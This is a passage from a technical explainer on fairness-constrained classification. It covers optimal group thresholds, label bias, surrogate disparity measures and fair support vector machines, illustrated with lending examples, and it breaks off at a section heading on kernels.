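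Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give one theory that covers these cases. It applies to any disparity that is linear in the decisions, meaning that each approval raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the most powerful statistical test with a given false alarm rate. Here accuracy replaces power, and the tolerance replaces the false alarm rate. The theory gives explicit thresholds for any tolerance, whereas much of the earlier work gave only their general form or covered only exact equality. It also covers equalized odds, with two multipliers instead of one, and lenders with unequal error costs, for whom the cost α from the cost-sensitive rule replaces 1/2 as the starting point.

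### The same classifier from weighted training

The thresholds can also go into the training objective as weights on the errors. By the cost-sensitive rule, the threshold in group a is 0.6 if approving a defaulter there has weight 0.6 and refusing a repayer has weight 0.4. Swapping the two weights in group b gives a threshold of 0.4. Minimising this weighted error produces the fair classifier of the example without a fairness constraint. An earlier version of that work by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) uses these weights in one training method and, in another, resamples the four cells in the same proportions.

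The developer doesn't know the right weights in advance but can find them by bisection on λ. The result holds for the average number of mistakes. Training with a convex loss may or may not find the same classifier.

Menon and Williamson suggest estimating p with ordinary logistic regression and adjusting the thresholds afterwards. A lender can then try many values of λ without retraining. They tested this on German credit data, with applicants over and under 25 as the groups. They used a second logistic regression to predict the group from the features. Their method was generally competitive with one that trains with a smooth stand-in for the disparity, and it made fewer errors when the limit was strict.

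### When the classifier cannot see the group

A group-blind classifier cannot apply two thresholds, because it does not know which one an applicant should face. Menon and Williamson show that the best it can do is to use the features to estimate the group. Let q be the probability that an applicant with these features belongs to group a. The expected charge for an approval is now an average over the two groups, and the rule for demographic parity is

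p > 1/2 + (λ/2) · (q/π_a − (1 − q)/π_b).

If the features carry no information about the group, q equals π_a, so the correction is zero and the threshold stays at 1/2. If they determine the group, q is 1 or 0 and the rule matches the group-aware one. In between, the threshold rises as the features make it more likely that the applicant belongs to group a. For equal opportunity, the correction compares the groups' probabilities among repayers and is multiplied by p.

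This can lead to strange decisions. Suppose again that there are two equally large groups, and that the lender sees only each applicant's chance of repaying. Between 0.2 and 0.8 both groups are equally common, so q is 1/2 and changing these decisions does not change the gap. The lender can narrow it only by changing decisions about applicants above 0.8, who all belong to group a, and applicants below 0.2, who all belong to group b. To remove the gap, the lender has to refuse people whose chance is between 0.8 and 0.9 and approve people whose chance is between 0.1 and 0.2.

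| Gap | Added error, group-aware | Added error, group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 0.31 points | 4.06 points |
| 0 | 1.25 points | 8.75 points |

Without a limit, knowing an applicant's group would not help this lender, since the best threshold is 0.5 for everyone. The entire difference between the columns comes from having to meet the limit without knowing the group. The group-blind rule also treats people according to a guess about their group, which a legislator who restricted the use of the attribute may not have intended.

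*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) shows that λ, the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed, can never exceed 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. With a group-aware classifier under equal opportunity, λ stays below a fixed bound even as ε goes to zero, but with a group-blind classifier, for every ε there are populations in which λ is of the order of 1/ε.

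A small example with demographic parity shows why. Suppose two equally large groups contain applicants of two visible types. The first type repays 90% of the time and the second 10%. The first type makes up 52% of group a and 48% of group b. Approving only the first type gives an error of 10% and a 4-point gap in approval rates. A group-aware lender can bring both approval rates to 50% by refusing a few first-type applicants in group a and approving a few second-type applicants in group b, which raises the error by 1.6 points. A group-blind lender must treat each type the same way in both groups, so it can close the gap only by giving both types the same chance of approval, which raises the error to 50%. Removing 4 points of disparity therefore lowers its accuracy by 40 points, so λ is 10, compared with 0.4 for the group-aware lender. If the shares were 51% and 49%, λ for the group-blind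 lender would be 20.

### When the limit costs nothing

A limit on disparity doesn't reduce accuracy if the most accurate classifier already satisfies it. Otherwise, the most accurate classifier within the limit has a disparity equal to the tolerance. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021) prove this for demographic parity in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*. In the example of the evenly spread chances, a tolerance of 25 points or more doesn't reduce accuracy. The two groups' distributions of chances can differ without any loss of accuracy, as long as similar shares of each group lie above the threshold.

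In Menon and Williamson's analysis, whether a limit on disparity reduces accuracy depends on how closely predictions of the label align with predictions of the group. If the features that predict repayment are not the ones that predict membership of group a, an accurate classifier produces little disparity. A group-blind classifier also produces little disparity when its features reveal little about the group, since it cannot then treat the groups very differently. This does not contradict Hou and Zhang. In the example with two types, the gap is only 4 points, so a tolerance of 5 points does not reduce accuracy, but a tolerance of 1 point reduces it by 30 points.

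A lender who foresees every outcome can satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds without losing accuracy, since it approves all repayers and no defaulters in either group. Demographic parity still reduces its accuracy. In the earlier lending example, the way to close the 20-point gap with the fewest errors is to approve 40 defaulters in group b, which raises the error from zero to 4%. Every changed decision is a certain mistake, so each point of reduction in the gap adds the same amount of error. In the example with evenly spread chances, the first reductions add little error because some applicants are close to the threshold.

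### More groups and more than two decisions

With more than two groups, exact demographic parity still requires only one threshold per group. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban show that group g's threshold is 1/2 + t_g/(2π_g), where the t_g sum to zero. With two groups, the t_g are λ and −λ, as before.

Lenders may also have to consider several attributes at once, such as sex and race. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, find that the threshold then moves by a weighted sum of the applicant's probabilities of belonging to each group. The rule applies to limits on the difference or the ratio of the rates, and to both group-aware and group-blind classifiers. In a 2025 version of the paper, they also show that weighted training can produce this rule, but the weights on the two kinds of mistake then vary by applicant instead of by group.

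Thresholds are not enough when there are more than two possible decisions, such as refusal, a small loan and a large loan. The usual rule then picks the most probable class. Denis and colleagues show that the optimal group-aware rule under demographic parity instead adds a correction to each class's probability and picks the class with the largest total. Their result covers two groups and assumes that exact ties between classes almost never occur. This assumption fails for features with only a few possible values, but adding a little random noise to the estimated probabilities restores it in practice.

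Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, remove the assumption and cover group-blind classifiers, several groups and all three of the usual disparity measures. For demographic parity, the adjusted score of class j is

p_j + Σ_g λ_{j,g} · (1 − q_g/π_g),

where p_j is the probability of class j and q_g is the probability that the applicant belongs to group g. Suppose large loans go to group a too often. The multiplier for that pair is then positive, and features that make membership in group a more likely than average reduce the score for a large loan. In a tie, the classifier may have to choose at random, with probabilities that keep it within the tolerance. They also add a small reward for randomness to the objective, which replaces the sudden switch between classes with a smooth formula that is easier to estimate from data.

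### Biased labels and the dispute over the trade-off

All these results measure accuracy against labels from the same distribution that defines the problem. A constraint can never make the best classifier more accurate on those labels, because it only removes candidates. It can still improve a trained model that lies above the trade-off curve. Menon and Williamson stress that the accuracy lost in their analysis comes from the problem itself, not from a particular technique.

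Some researchers doubt that accuracy should be measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are wrong in a way that hurts one group, the classifier that matches them best is not the most accurate one. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint can then raise accuracy against the true labels.

Suppose group a has 1,200 applicants and group b has 400. In each group the features divide applicants into a promising half, 80% of whom repay, and an unpromising half, 20% of whom repay. The best classifier approves the promising half of each group and is right 80% of the time. The records for group a are correct, but a biased process has recorded half of the repayers in group b as defaulters.

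| Group b | Truly repay | Truly default | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising (200) | 160 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Unpromising (200) | 40 | 160 | 20 | 180 |

Most of the promising applicants in group b now appear to be defaulters, so ordinary training refuses the whole group.

| Classifier | Mistakes against the records | Mistakes against the truth |
|---|---|---|
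| Approve the promising half of each group | 380 | 320 |
| Approve the promising half of group a only | 340 | 440 |
| Refuse everyone | 700 | 800 |

Equal opportunity, measured on the biased records, rules out the second classifier, which approves 80% of the recorded repayers in group a and none in group b. Under this constraint, a lender who refuses all of group b must also refuse all of group a, which adds hundreds of mistakes. The first classifier satisfies the constraint because the biased process affected repayers at random, so 80% of the remaining ones are still in the promising half. Training with the constraint finds this classifier, and true accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80%.

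In their general model, group b makes up a share r of the population and the best classifier has error rate e. A repayer in group b stays in the data with probability β⁺ and a defaulter with probability β⁻, and a repayer who stays is mislabelled with probability v. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β⁺(1 − 2v) − eβ⁻] > 0
(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β⁻ − eβ⁺(1 − 2v)] > 0.

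The first line requires that, over both groups together, promising applicants still have more recorded repayments than recorded defaults. The second requires the opposite for unpromising applicants. If group b is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, both conditions hold however strong the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled repayers and some defaulters remain.

When the first condition fails, the constraint does harm. Suppose each group has 400 applicants and the records mislabel 90% of group b's repayers. Judged by the records, the classifier with the highest true accuracy makes 268 mistakes and refusing everyone makes 220, so constrained training produces a classifier that refuses everyone. Its true accuracy is 50%, compared with 65% without the constraint, because the lender would still have decided well for group a.

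The result also depends on the fairness measure. Equalized odds fails under mislabelling, because the best classifier in the first example has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group a and 40% in group b. Equalized odds works if the records only omit repayers, but demographic parity fails there. If everyone's outcome is predictable, half of each group would repay and half of group b's repayers are missing, the best classifier approves half of group a but only a third of the group b members who remain in the records. Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity is also inadequate under mislabelling, but the best classifier in the first example meets it, since it approves half of each group.

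Giving group b's recorded repayers more weight can correct either kind of bias alone. It fails when both occur together and offset each other, because the recorded share of repayers can then look normal and there seems to be nothing to correct. This can happen, for example, if half of the repayers are mislabelled and two thirds of the defaulters are missing.

The recovery depends on strong assumptions. The best classifier must approve the same share of each group and have the same error rate in both, errors and biases must occur at random within each group, and the sample must be unlimited. The classifier must also use the group or infer it from other features. For example, if the promising part of group b were 30% instead of 50%, the best classifier would approve 80% of the repayers in group a and 63% of those in group b, so equal opportunity would exclude it even with perfect records.

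Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relaxes some of these assumptions. The recovery result extends to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier in the family is fair and satisfies a robustness condition, and that the bias is within certain limits. The true optimum must still be fair, so the extension does not help where groups really differ in the relevant rates.

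Blum and Stangl argue that equal base rates are realistic in some settings, and cite alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ sharply between groups although the offences are about equally common. A lender whose records show 50% of one group repaying and 30% of another needs evidence from outside those records to tell whether the difference is real. If it is, equal opportunity will usually reduce accuracy somewhat. If data collection or labelling produced the difference, the same constraint may bring the classifier's predictions closer to the truth.

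## Replacing the disparity with a function that can be optimised

The objectives so far contain the disparity itself, which is a difference between two rates computed by counting decisions. Like the number of mistakes, the disparity changes only in steps, so it gives a training algorithm no useful gradient (the slope of the objective with respect to each model parameter). For example, classifier A approves 42 of the 60 repayers in group b. If a tiny change in the parameters moves no score across zero, the lender still approves 42, and the slope of the disparity is zero. When one of these repayers' scores crosses zero, the group's true positive rate jumps by 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points, and the slope is undefined at the jump.

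A convex loss such as the hinge loss gets round this problem for mistakes, but the disparity is more awkward. For demographic parity it is

D(f) = avgₐ 1[f(x) > 0] − avg_b 1[f(x) > 0],

where avgₐ and avg_b are averages over the two groups and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A surrogate puts a function φ with a usable slope in place of the step:

D_φ(f) = avgₐ φ(f(x)) − avg_b φ(f(x)).

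For equal opportunity, the averages are taken over repayers only. If φ is convex and the score is linear in the parameters, the first average is convex and the second is concave because of its minus sign, so their sum is generally neither. If φ is concave, the first term is concave and the second convex, which leads to the same problem. The constraint |D_φ(f)| ≤ ε therefore stays convex only if φ is both convex and concave, that is, a straight line.

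### The candidates

With the straight line φ(t) = t, the surrogate is the difference between the groups' average scores. This is the linear form of Donini and colleagues. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues had earlier proposed limiting the covariance between group and score,

(1/n) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ),

where zᵢ is +1 in group a and −1 in group b, and z̄ is the average of the zᵢ. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the covariance is the difference in average scores multiplied by 2nₐn_b/n², so the two forms differ only in scale. With 800 and 200 applicants the factor is 0.32, and a limit of 0.032 on the covariance allows the average scores to differ by 0.1.

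Zafar and colleagues later used φ(t) = min(0, t), which ignores how high an approved applicant's score is. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, call this the convex-concave relaxation. In their example, it follows the true gap more closely than the straight line does. However, the resulting problem is hard to solve, and the solution a solver finds is not guaranteed to be the best one.

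A third proposal, by Yongkai Wu and colleagues, gets rid of the minus sign. The gap equals group a's approval rate plus group b's refusal rate, minus 1:

D(f) = avgₐ 1[f(x) > 0] + avg_b 1[f(x) < 0] − 1.

Replacing both steps with a convex function κ that is never below the step gives a convex upper bound, D_κ. A concave function δ that is never above the step gives a concave lower bound, D_δ. The developer then imposes one limit on each bound, and both constraints are convex. Wu and colleagues suggest κ(t) = max(0, 1 + t) and δ(t) = min(1, t).

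The other common choices follow the general formula for D_φ. The hinge form uses max(0, 1 + t) for both groups, and the log-sigmoid form is similar but smooth. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), rises from 0 to 1 like the step function, but gradually.

| Form | Function of the score t | Convex for linear scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or covariance | t | Yes |
| Convex-concave | min(0, t) | No |
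| Paired bounds | max(0, 1 + t) above, min(1, t) below | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + t) | No |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^t) | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | No |

The "no" entries assume that the constraint or penalty applies to the gap in both directions. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg's SearchFair algorithm avoids this by using a convex version of the signed gap.

### Eight applicants

In the earlier example, two groups of four applicants have equal average scores but unequal approval rates. Everyone in group a scores 0.5, while the scores in group b are 2, 2, −1 and −1. The linear surrogate is therefore zero, although the true gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points.

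Subtracting 1 from every score changes group a's scores to −0.5 and group b's to 1, 1, −2 and −2. The lender now refuses all of group a and still approves half of group b, so the gap has reversed. Both averages are −0.5, so the linear surrogate is still zero.

| | Original scores | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group a | 100% | 0% |
| Approved in group b | 50% | 50% |
| True gap | 0.50 | −0.50 |
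| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Convex-concave | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hinge | 0 | −0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sigmoid, scores multiplied by 8 | 0.48 | −0.48 |

The convex-concave form happens to be exact for the original scores but has the wrong sign after the shift. The hinge form misses the first gap and matches the second. Only the sigmoid has the right sign both times. The ordinary sigmoid gives a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 50, because most of these scores are so close to zero that it gives them similar values. Multiplying the scores by 8 before applying the sigmoid removes most of that error.

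### The intercept and the flexible model

The failure under the shift is general because many models have the form f(x) = g(x) + b, where the intercept b is a constant added to everyone's score. Changing b moves both groups' average scores by the same amount, so the difference between them does not depend on b. Lohaus and colleagues prove this for both published versions of the linear form. On synthetic data, they train a linear classifier under the constraint and then slide its boundary sideways. The constraint is satisfied exactly as well as before, but the true demographic parity gap changes.

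Under the linear form, the fairness term acts on every part of the model except the intercept, which the training loss alone sets. This is a serious weakness because the intercept largely determines how many people the lender approves.

A second problem arises with models that can fit complicated boundaries. Lohaus and colleagues trained and tested a kernel classifier, which scores an applicant by similarity to the training examples, using 1,000 training and test points from the Adult census data. They varied both the tolerance and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple. With weak regularisation, the tolerance made no difference to the demographic parity gap on test data. A stricter tolerance reduced the gap only when regularisation was stronger.

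They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few scores by a large amount. Suppose group b's average score is 0.2 below group a's. If group b has 200 members, the model can close this difference by raising a single score by 40. If that score belongs to a repayer and is already 2, raising it changes neither the lender's decision nor the hinge loss, which is zero for any margin above 1. The constraint then holds exactly, but the true gap is unchanged.

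### Paired bounds that no model satisfies

Wu and colleagues' pair of bounds cannot miss a disparity in this way, since the true gap always lies between them. But the bounds are far apart. With the suggested functions, κ(t) is at least 1 + t and δ(t) is at most t, so κ exceeds δ by at least 1 at every score. Each bound adds an average from each of the two groups, so D_κ is always at least 2 above D_δ. For the eight applicants, the bounds are −1 and 1.5, and the true gap is 0.5.

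If a developer required both bounds to be within ε of zero, ε would have to be at least 1. That would restrict nothing, because two rates cannot differ by more than 1. Wu and colleagues instead calculate a separate limit for each bound from the most extreme gaps the family of models can produce. They prove that any model whose bounds fall within those limits has a true gap within the chosen tolerance.

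Lohaus and colleagues checked whether such a model exists. On their synthetic data, no linear classifier satisfied both constraints at any tolerance up to 1.13. When the tolerance in one direction was zero, the tolerance in the other had to exceed 1.95 before any classifier satisfied both. These figures come from one small dataset, and the constraints may be easier to satisfy on other data. But the guarantee was useless on this dataset, because no linear classifier satisfied both constraints at any tolerance that would have restricted the classifier.

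### When average scores are a reliable guide

Donini and colleagues were aware that their linear form is an approximation, and they give a condition under which it tracks the true gap. The approval decision can be written as (1 + sign f(x))/2, where the sign is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. For each group g, let

e_g = avg_g (sign f(x) − f(x)),

which is the amount by which the average sign exceeds the average score. Then

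D(f) = ½(avgₐ f − avg_b f) + ½(eₐ − e_b),

and therefore

|D(f)| ≤ ½|avgₐ f − avg_b f| + Δ, with Δ = ½(|eₐ| + |e_b|).

For equal opportunity, all the averages are taken over repayers. The linear form approximates the true gap well if Δ is small, which happens if most scores are close to +1 or −1, or if the deviations cancel out within each group. For the eight applicants, eₐ is 0.5 and e_b is −0.5, so Δ is 0.5. The linear term is zero, and the bound equals the true gap.

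Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition comes too late to help. Δ contains the sign function, so it is not convex in the model, and the developer cannot add it to the training problem without losing the advantage of the linear form. Donini and colleagues check the condition after training, but by then anyone with the data can compute the true gap directly, so the bound is unnecessary. The condition would be useful if Δ were small for every model in some family, because the constraint would then guarantee low disparity in advance. Lohaus and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a family exists.

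### Examples far from the boundary

Yao and colleagues extend this comparison to any φ. They call the difference D − D_φ the surrogate-fairness gap:

D(f) − D_φ(f) = avgₐ (1[f(x) > 0] − φ(f(x))) − avg_b (1[f(x) > 0] − φ(f(x))).

The true disparity is at most the size of D_φ plus the size of this gap. Training reduces the size of D_φ but does not directly affect the gap. In the example of the eight applicants, when the linear form is used, the gap accounts for the whole disparity.

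Applicants far from the decision boundary can make the gap very large if φ has no upper limit. Under the linear form, an approved applicant with a score of 20 counts as 20 approvals. Suppose ten of the 200 applicants in group b have such scores and φ matches the step for everyone else. The surrogate then overstates group b's approval rate by 10 × 19/200, or 95 percentage points. A constraint to equalise the surrogate would push the lender to approve far fewer people in group b.

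Yao and colleagues found such outlying scores in logistic regression models trained on three datasets. They made up 7.6% of the scores on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit. Almost all of the people with these scores had positive predictions, so their contributions added up instead of cancelling.

Their first remedy is the general sigmoid, φ(t) = σ(wt), where a larger w makes the curve steeper. Its values stay below 1, so no applicant can count for more than one approval. If every score is far enough from zero for φ to be within γ of the correct 0 or 1, each group's average is off by at most γ. A surrogate gap of at most ε then guarantees a true gap of at most ε + 2γ. Yao and colleagues state a tighter bound, ε/2 + γ, but it cannot be right for this function. With a very steep sigmoid, γ is almost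 zero and the surrogate gap nearly equals the true gap, so the true gap can be close to ε, which is above ε/2 + γ.

Applicants near the boundary do not meet the condition, but the sigmoid is wrong by at most one half for each of them. In the lending example, each such applicant adds at most 0.06 points to the bound in group a and 0.25 points in group b, which is a quarter the size of group a. Partly for this reason, Yao and colleagues recommend balancing the groups before training. In their experiments, dropping members of the larger group or duplicating members of the smaller one reduced the disparity but sometimes lowered accuracy.

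A very steep sigmoid is flat almost everywhere, like the step it replaces, so training stalls again. At a score of 1, the slope of the curve is 0.2 for w = 1, 0.003 for w = 8 and 0.000002 for w = 16. Yao and colleagues tried w = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and chose the value with the best fairness on validation data. The table gives the demographic parity gaps of linear classifiers on test data, in percentage points with standard deviations. The groups are defined by sex in Adult, age in Bank Marketing and race in COMPAS.

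| Fairness term | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| Linear | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 2.2 |
| Hinge | 5.1 ± 2.5 | 3.5 ± 3.7 | 3.3 ± 2.1 |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| General sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |

Every surrogate, including the linear one, removed most of the gap. The general sigmoid left the smallest average gap on all three datasets, but its lead over the linear form was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Adult. It was also slightly less accurate than the linear form, with 80.5% against 81.0% on Adult and 62.7% against 63.6% on COMPAS. Since all the classifiers were linear, the experiment does not show how these surrogates behave in the flexible models that worried Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg.

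The second remedy, called balanced surrogates, corrects the surrogate during training. It multiplies φ by a factor c in group b only, and sets

c = (avgₐ φ − D)/avg_b φ,

which makes the surrogate gap equal to the true gap for the current model. If the average of φ is 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b, and the true gap is 0.3, then c is 0.75. The algorithm retrains with this factor, recalculates it, and repeats until it settles. On Adult, this lowered the gap from 6.0 to 5.3 points with the linear form and from 5.1 to 4.2 with the hinge form. It raised the gap from 3.3 to 3.7 with the ordinary sigmoid and from 2.9 to 3.7 with the general one. All four changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Yao and colleagues suggest that when the surrogate is already close to the true gap, matching it even more closely on the training data may not carry over to new data.

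### Three conditions on a pair of losses

These failures all come from considering the fairness term alone. In practice a developer minimises it together with a loss, which also restricts the scores. Song and colleagues ask when minimising the combined objective gives the right decisions, even if the surrogate by itself is a poor measure of disparity.

They start from the result that a suitable λ turns a limit on disparity into a reward for scores that predict group membership badly. The surrogate objective is

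R_L(f) − λ · R_M(f),

where L is the loss for predicting the label and M the loss for predicting the group. Let L₊ and L₋ be the loss for an applicant who repays and for one who defaults, and let Mₐ and M_b be the loss M for a member of each group. As before, p is an applicant's chance of repaying, q the probability that the applicant belongs to group a, and α the cost of approving a defaulter. Under demographic parity, the best group-blind classifier approves when

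(p − α) − λ(q − β) > 0,

where β equals πₐ, group a's share of the population, if the limit is on the difference between the approval rates. At α = 1/2 this is the rule from the previous section on a new scale, with the old λ divided by 2πₐπ_b.

Song and colleagues call a pair of losses fairness-aware Fisher consistent if, for every applicant on whom this rule is not tied, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected objective than the best score. This adapts the idea of a classification-calibrated loss to an objective with two parts. They prove that a pair has this property for demographic parity exactly when three conditions on the slopes at a score of zero hold:

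1. L₊′(0) < L₋′(0)
2. L₊′(0) − L₋′(0) = Mₐ′(0) − M_b′(0)
3. αL₊′(0) + (1 − α)L₋′(0) = λ[βMₐ′(0) + (1 − β)M_b′(0)]

The theorem assumes that all four functions are convex with a slope at zero, and that each applicant's expected objective is strictly convex in the score and has a finite minimum. It does not cover the sigmoid, which is not convex.

To see where the conditions come from, take a single applicant and calculate the slope of the expected objective at a score of zero:

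pL₊′(0) + (1 − p)L₋′(0) − λ[qMₐ′(0) + (1 − q)M_b′(0)].

Conditions 2 and 3 reduce this to

(L₊′(0) − L₋′(0)) · [(p − α) − λ(q − β)].

The first factor is negative by condition 1, so the slope at zero is negative whenever the best classifier approves. Since the objective is convex, its minimum then lies at a positive score. When the best classifier refuses, the slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative score.

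Condition 2, which has no counterpart in ordinary classification, sets the scale of the fairness term relative to the loss. If M were twice as steep and both sides of condition 3 were zero, the bracket would contain 2λ instead of λ, and training would find the best classifier for a penalty twice as strong as intended. A developer who already tries a range of λ can tolerate this. Failing condition 3 moves the decision boundary in a way that changing λ will not generally correct.

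Logistic regression with the linear penalty passes the test. The losses are L₊(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) and L₋(t) = log(1 + e^t), with slopes of −1/2 and 1/2 at zero. The fairness term uses Mₐ(t) = (πₐ − 1)t and M_b(t) = πₐt, which together give the covariance between group and score. These functions have slopes of πₐ − 1 and πₐ, or −0.2 and 0.8 in the lending example.

- Condition 1 holds because −1/2 is less than 1/2.
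- Condition 2 holds because both differences equal −1.
- Condition 3 holds at α = 1/2 and β = πₐ because both sides are zero. The left side is ½ × (−½) + ½ × ½, and the sum in brackets on the right is πₐ(πₐ − 1) + (1 − πₐ)πₐ.

Equal opportunity has three similar conditions, which become the same as these when the weighted slopes of the fairness term cancel, as they do here.

### The largest usable λ

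The remaining assumption, that the objective has a finite minimum, limits how strong the penalty can be. For logistic regression with the linear penalty, an applicant's expected objective at score t is

log(1 + e^t) − St, where S = p − λ(q − πₐ).

Its minimum is at the score for which σ(t) = S. In ordinary logistic regression σ(t) would equal the chance of repaying, p. The penalty replaces p with an adjusted chance, lower for applicants who probably belong to group a and higher for the rest, and the lender approves if it exceeds 1/2. This works only while S is between 0 and 1. If S is negative, the objective keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity, and if S is above 1, it keeps falling in the other direction. The largest usable value is therefore

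λ_max = the smaller of
- the lowest p/(q − πₐ) among applicants with q > πₐ
- the lowest (1 − p)/(πₐ − q) among applicants with q < πₐ.

In the example of evenly spread chances, nobody in group a has a chance below 0.2 and nobody in group b has one above 0.8, so the limit on λ for a group-aware lender is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Closing the demographic parity gap takes a λ of 0.2, which the limit allows. But if group a also included a few applicants with a 5% chance of repaying, the limit would be 0.1. The penalty would then become unusable long before the gap closed, because of people the lender would refuse anyway. Song and colleagues note that no limit on λ can be stated without knowing the data, since a p close to 0 or 1 can bring λ_max close to zero.

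This happens because the logistic loss grows no faster than a straight line, so a linear penalty can outweigh it. Song and colleagues also analyse the exponential loss, e^(−yt), with a linear penalty. As long as nobody's outcome is certain, this loss grows faster than any straight line in both directions, so the objective has a minimum for every λ.

Within the limit, there is also a guarantee for models that come close to the minimum without reaching it. Call R_α(f) − λR_β(f) the fairness-aware risk, where R_α is the cost of actual mistakes about the label and R_β the cost of actual mistakes about the group. For the logistic pair, Song and colleagues prove that

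excess fairness-aware risk ≤ min{1/2, √(½ × excess surrogate risk)},

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value over all functions. If training ends 0.02 above the lowest surrogate risk, the fairness-aware risk is at most 0.1 above its own minimum. Reducing this to 0.01 requires a surrogate excess of 0.0002, which is a hundred times smaller. The bound applies to the two parts combined, so a model within it may still have more disparity than the best one if it makes fewer mistakes.

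Song and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two features and 20,000 examples, repeating each setting 20 times. They had to confine the features to a box because λ_max would be zero if the features were unbounded. Inside the box, λ_max was 1.1808. They fixed λ at 0.6, α at 1/2 and β at πₐ, then varied one of the three at a time. The excess fairness-aware risk was lowest at the values the theory prescribes. The excess risk stayed small as λ increased to 1.18 and rose steeply beyond that. In their study of real credit records, too strong a penalty similarly increased the disparity again.

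### Why the right losses can still give the wrong model

The linear penalty thus passes a strict test with logistic regression, although Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg show that it does not depend on the intercept. Both results hold because the three conditions concern one applicant's score at a time, and the guarantee covers the minimum over all functions, where the model can give any applicant any score without affecting anyone else's. In that setting, the penalty lowers the scores of likely members of group a and raises the others' scores, which changes the decisions that need to change.

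In a restricted family, the scores cannot be set independently. For the eight applicants, suppose that training can change only the intercept, which adds the same constant to every score. The linear penalty is then zero for every intercept, so λ has no effect. The logistic loss alone determines whether the lender ends up with a 50-point gap in favour of group a or group b, even though the losses still satisfy all three conditions. An ordinary linear model is less extreme because the penalty can change the weights on the features, but each weight affects many scores at once, so the family may not contain the best rule. The simulation by Song and colleagues does not test this case, because their model received the true p and q of each example as inputs and its family therefore contained the best rule.

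A very flexible model comes closer to the set of all functions, but the limit on λ becomes the problem instead. If no two applicants in the training set have the same features, the model can fit each person's record separately. For a defaulter in group a, p = 0 and q = 1, so S is −λ(1 − πₐ). This is negative for every positive λ, so no positive λ is usable on such a sample. The model can lower the objective indefinitely by pushing down the scores of group a's defaulters and pushing up those of group b's repayers. This changes no decisions, because the lender already refuses those defaulters and approves those repayers. Regularisation keeps the scores bounded, which fits the finding on Adult that the tolerance affected the true gap only when regularisation was strong.

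## Convex problems: support vector machines and linear models

The linear surrogate can be a poor estimate of the true disparity, but it keeps the training problem convex when the scores are linear in the parameters. A standard solver can then find the best solution from any starting point. Several methods build on this, and one also corrects for the surrogate's errors by measuring the true disparity during training.

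### The fair support vector machine

A linear support vector machine gives each applicant the score f(x) = w·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Training looks for the weight vector w that minimises

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) + r‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and r sets the strength of regularisation. Donini and colleagues add one condition for equal opportunity. They average the feature vectors of the repayers in each group and subtract one average from the other to get a vector u. The average score of a group's repayers is the score of their average feature vector, so the two groups' average scores differ by w·u. The condition is

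|w·u| ≤ ε.

At ε = 0, the weight vector must be perpendicular to u, so the average repayer in each group gets the same score.

Suppose a lender uses three features:

| Average repayer | Income ($10,000s) | Years in current job | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Group b | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference u | 4 | 2 | −1 |

The weights (0.5, 1, −1) give the average repayer a score of 6 in group a and 1 in group b, so w·u = 5. The weights (−1.25, 2, −1) give the average repayer a score of 0.5 in both groups, so w·u = 0.

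The condition amounts to two linear inequalities, w·u ≤ ε and −w·u ≤ ε. Ordinary support vector machines already solve a quadratic problem with linear inequalities, so existing solvers can handle these two as well. With k groups and zero tolerance, there are k − 1 vectors like u, and w must be at right angles to all of them.

A positive tolerance is harder to interpret than zero because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every weight by 10 divides w·u by 10 without changing any decisions. At zero tolerance, the scale makes no difference. Donini and colleagues used zero in their main experiments, which also left them one fewer setting to choose. When they raised ε in steps from 0 to 0.3 on the drug-use data, the error fell and the equal opportunity gap grew.

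### The kernel form

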